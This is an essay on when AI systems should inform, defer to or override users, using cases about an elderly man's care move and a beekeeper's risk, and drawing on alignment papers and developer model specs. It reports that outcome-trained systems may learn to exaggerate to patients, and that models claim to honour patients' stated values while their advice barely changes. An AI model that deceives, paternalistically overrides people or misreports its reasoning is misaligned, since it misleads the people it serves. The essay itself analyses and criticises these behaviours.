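This policy needs a rule for when to stop. There is always another fact about care residences, and a system that mentioned one every evening until Tomas agreed to move would be wearing him down. A sensible rule is to reopen the question only when the system has something new to tell him. The policy also requires time to talk and a person who can understand the answer.

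### Acting on a prediction

An ideal adviser is most useful when asking the person is impossible or absurd. Nobody can ask Tomas while he is unconscious, and when he is awake he won't want to approve every ingredient of his dinner. In both situations, a considerate friend would do what Tomas would want if he knew what the friend knows. An ideal adviser is less useful for the move, because better-informed versions of Tomas may disagree about it and he may not accept the authority of any of them.

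The advice Josef gets depends on what the designers count as an error of reasoning. Josef already has the facts, so his adviser will presumably agree with him unless the designers count accepting a 5% risk for the sake of his bees as an error. If they do, the adviser will tell him to give up the bees.

The case for relying on predicted experience is strongest for people who can't say what they want, or who have learned to expect very little. A woman with advanced dementia may be unable to choose between two rooms but be visibly calmer in one. But a system that took the surveys at face value would choose the residence for Tomas even if he agreed that he would be happier there and still wanted to stay at home.

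It would also refuse Josef his hives. Suppose he would live ten more years without the bees and rate each at 6.5 out of 10, for a total of 65. With the bees he rates a year at 7, but the added risk lowers his expected remaining years to about 8, for a total of about 56. Keeping the bees would give the higher total only if he rated his years with them above about 8.1. Josef could accept all these numbers and still want the hives, because he isn't trying to maximise the total.

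### Following the norms of a role

Professionals serve people without simply maximising their preferences. A solicitor may tell a client that his will is unwise and then draw it up as he asked. A care planner hired by a daughter doesn't sign her competent father into a residence without his agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow similar standards, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system's role. The standards for a system with a narrow task would be specific to that task, while those for a general-purpose assistant would describe what a good assistant does.

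This policy protects Tomas without requiring anyone to estimate his utilities. Under ordinary norms for an assistant, the system would help Ana compare the options, tell her that her father has to agree, and leave him at home if he doesn't. It would tell Josef about the risks and then order the hives.

However, the answer depends on the system's role. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) contrasts nurses, whose training may emphasise holistic care and speaking up for the patient, with physicians, who may focus more on diagnosis and treatment. Ana's system could similarly act as her assistant, her father's advocate or a booking agent for the residence. A role's norms can also be bad. In the mid-twentieth century, many doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. So people need some way to criticise the norms, and they will probably do so by pointing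 to what patients want and how they fare.

### Correcting a mistake or overriding a wish

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good, without their agreement. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill illustrated its limits with a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he would only risk falling, others should warn him and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think.

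If a false belief about kitchens explains Tomas's choice, he resembles the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, while Josef resembles the man who knows the danger and crosses anyway. To tell the two situations apart, the system can try to state the fact the person is missing. Tomas could check that the residence has kitchens, and this might change his mind. "You would be better off there" isn't a fact of this kind, because he could know everything about the residence and still disagree. Ana's claim that he doesn't know what living there is like falls in between, because it may be true, but nobody can give him that knowledge just by telling him something.

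Serious arguments support going beyond correction. Josef may say "5%" without taking the number in, still picturing himself as the exception. If he dies, he also loses any chance to reconsider. Many societies already override informed choices, for example by requiring adults to wear seat belts.

One argument against overruling Josef is that the system would need to know what matters in his life as well as how dangerous the bees are. Outsiders shouldn't be confident that they know what matters to him, since relatives misjudge about a third of patients' treatment choices and people who imagine an illness often misjudge life with it. A widely used system would also repeat a mistake with everyone like Josef, while a neighbour who wrongly stopped him would harm only one man. The system's owner may profit from the interference, as the company that runs the residence would. The comparison with seat-belt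 laws is weaker than it looks, because those laws are public and voters can repeal them, whereas Josef may never find out why his order failed.

On balance, the arguments for paternalism justify warning Josef, checking that he has understood, and perhaps making him wait a day, but they do much less to justify refusing him the hives.

How the system influences people also matters. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe a "paternalism loophole" in systems that developers train on outcomes. Patients who overestimate a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so such a system would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan compare this with flattery, which also deceives people, but to win their approval rather than to improve their outcomes. They would therefore make honesty a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. The system could still choose what to emphasize and when to say it,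 as an honest clinician does. Honesty is necessary but doesn't by itself prevent paternalism, because the system could still steer Tomas with true but one-sided remarks.

People can also ask a system to interfere with their later choices. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from having someone else set those goals. Josef might tell the system in winter that he means to give up the bees and that it should refuse him hives in spring. If it refuses, it is following his instruction. But he may have genuinely changed his mind by spring, so he needs a way to cancel the arrangement, perhaps after a week's wait.

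### What asking is worth

Asking takes time and effort, so a system needs to judge when it is worthwhile. Weighing Tomas's word against Ana's gave a 65% chance that he prefers home. Suppose the right plan scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. If the system acts now, it keeps him at home, and its expected score is 0.65.

Suppose it could first arrange a trial stay that reveals his preference with 90% reliability, at a cost of 0.1 for the trouble. By following the result, it would choose correctly 90% of the time, and

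$$0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

The stay is therefore worth arranging, and it would be at any cost below 0.25. The benefit depends on how sure the system already is:

| Chance that Tomas prefers home | Score for acting now | Score for a trial stay first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.85 |

In the bottom row the trial stay is a waste, because the system would keep Tomas at home whatever the result. The same is true in the 65% row if the stay is less than 65% reliable, even if it costs nothing. Moving Tomas by mistake may also be worse than keeping him at home by mistake, since Ana might have sold the house before anyone noticed. If a mistaken move scores −1 instead of 0, the trial stay is worth about 0.74, which is still better than acting now.

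Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result about assistance games, in which a robot can act, do nothing or leave the decision to a human. The robot always stays under the human's supervision if she is perfectly rational, but if she makes mistakes, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A system that treated a 65% chance that he prefers home as a certainty would have no reason to arrange the stay.

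They also show that someone who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may answer differently on different days. Tomas might be in this position if the house and the company at the residence matter to him in such different ways that he can't rank either above the other. He would then have no preference for the stay to reveal, and the system should let him answer "I can't say".

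The calculation counts a plan as right when Tomas prefers it. If the standard were how his life would feel, the system would have to record his moods during the stay, and it might reach the opposite conclusion from the same month. The stay might also change what he wants, or he might refuse to go. The calculation treats his refusal as one more disadvantage, which a large enough benefit could outweigh, whereas a system that informs people and follows their answer would drop the idea.

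### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that a system is aligned with a person when it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. Their main reasons are these:

- People build their preferences out of reasons and values, and a ranking leaves the reasons out. Tomas ranks home first whether he loves the house or is afraid of costing his daughter money.
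- Some values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one goal against another, such as choosing a bus route by time and price. They don't think that one reward can represent everything a person values.
- Preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so it is unclear what a system would have to match.
- Expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A consistent wish to humiliate a neighbour satisfies its conditions perfectly well.

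For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Their sample probably favours research on preferences, because they collected papers that cite four influential ones, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human comparisons.

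As an alternative, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI systems richer descriptions of what people care about, called "thick models of value". A thick model would record why something matters to a person and how it connects with their other values, and would separate values from cravings and passing fashions. For example, someone who asks an assistant about health may want vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. An assistant that learned this about Josef would give him different advice. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

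Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to aim for both safety and human flourishing, which they take to include health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. They compare alignment research with psychology, where researchers studied mental illness for decades and found that this could not show them what a good life is. To reduce the risk of paternalism, they want users and communities to choose the goals, and they accept that some people will just want a system that follows instructions.

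Kazeev and Phan prefer a fixed minimum standard. Under this standard, a system would aim for competence, meaning that it solves the person's actual problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and the law. They object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' negotiated norms because people with bad values would take part in the negotiation, and the procedure might endorse those values.

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that they reintroduce someone else's judgement. Edelman and colleagues make this objection to corrected preferences. They point out that nothing in a preference ranking determines what counts as full information, so whoever corrects the preferences has to decide. A thick model has the same problem, because it is supposed to pick out what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", and somebody would have to decide whether Josef's devotion to his bees is a value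 or a compulsion. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success, and treat a dispute about the goal as a legitimate disagreement about values. Their minimum standard would therefore stop the system from lying to Tomas, but it wouldn't settle the choice between his goal and Ana's.

Even a request for honesty needs interpretation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries, all from the PRISM dataset, would instruct an AI system to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But of the people who asked for truthfulness, some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. The answers averaged only 40 words, so the other 51% may also care about truthfulness but have mentioned something else.

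The reply is correct, but it isn't a reason to go back to preferences. A designer who learns preferences from behaviour also has to decide whose behaviour to use and which choices count as mistakes. Every approach includes somebody's judgement, so whether Tomas can find out what that judgement is and reject it matters more than whether it is there. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends publishing a company's rules on similar grounds, arguing that people who understand how and why an AI system treats them in a certain way can question that treatment.

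### What developers' rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It lists five things Claude should attend to in a request: what the person is asking for, the goals behind it, standards they would take for granted, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their long-term wellbeing. Anthropic wants Claude to balance these, and generally prefers good judgement to strict rules.

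Parts of this resemble the five policies. If a user wants Claude to fix a program in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may say so but should respect the user's wishes. By analogy, Claude would warn Josef but still order his hives. The rule about dependence partly resembles the ideal adviser, since it lets users rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". But Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. It wants Claude to avoid flattering users or encouraging isolation, and also to avoid moralising and paternalism. It calls the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one".

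The constitution also distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should only take into account. Ana is in the first group and Tomas is in the second. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. So if Ana asked Claude to help her persuade her father, it couldn't lie to him, but it might not have to argue his case. The best protection for Tomas may be that users' right to make decisions covers only their own lives, so Ana's doesn't extend to where he lives.

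OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. The model should therefore consider Tomas, but instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, and he is none of these.

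OpenAI distinguishes faithfulness from literal obedience. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the example of a user comparing job offers who has previously mentioned liking predictable hours. The model may use that preference if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. This would be a good rule for Ana's system too. The system could write in its plan, "I have assumed that Tomas would rather have company than stay in his house." Tomas could best correct that assumption, so the system would have to make sure that both he and Ana see the plan.

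OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe the norms of a role, which include a good deal of informing users and asking them questions. It is unclear how much these norms settle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the rules. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

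### Does a stated preference change the advice?

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether AI models' medical advice changes with what patients say they want. Four models each received two cases, a cancer patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Basu added a sentence to each case in which the patient either stated one of 12 preferences, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life, or said they had no particular preference. This made 104 trials. In each, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

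| Model | Rating with no preference stated | Average change when the patient stated one | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 63% |

The first column shows that the advice given to a patient who states no values depends on the model, so each model in effect has its own default preference. In every trial where the patient did state values, the model's output included a statement that it had taken them into account, but the advice often changed little or in an unexpected direction. Such a statement is therefore poor evidence that a person's wishes affected the advice.

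Basu describes the changes as 3–7% of the largest possible change. That appears to be a mistake, because 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale with a range of four is 13–27%, which matches the index used elsewhere in the paper. It is also unclear how large the changes should have been. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever he values, and a model that starts at 2 can move only one point towards gentler treatment. The models rated their own advice, each trial ran only once, and the study used only two cases. Developers have since released newer models.

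Basu then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive to the patient's values in the chest case. Telling it to list those values before reasoning made its advice slightly less sensitive to them. Telling it either to score each treatment against several criteria or to disclose its own default values made its advice shift in the right direction for one more of the eight preferences. None of the improvements was statistically reliable.

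Ana could run the same kind of check on her own system. She could give it her father's file twice, once with his statement that he wants to stay at home and once with it changed to say he wants to move. If both plans put him in the residence, his preference has made no difference to where he would live, even if the system mentions it respectfully.
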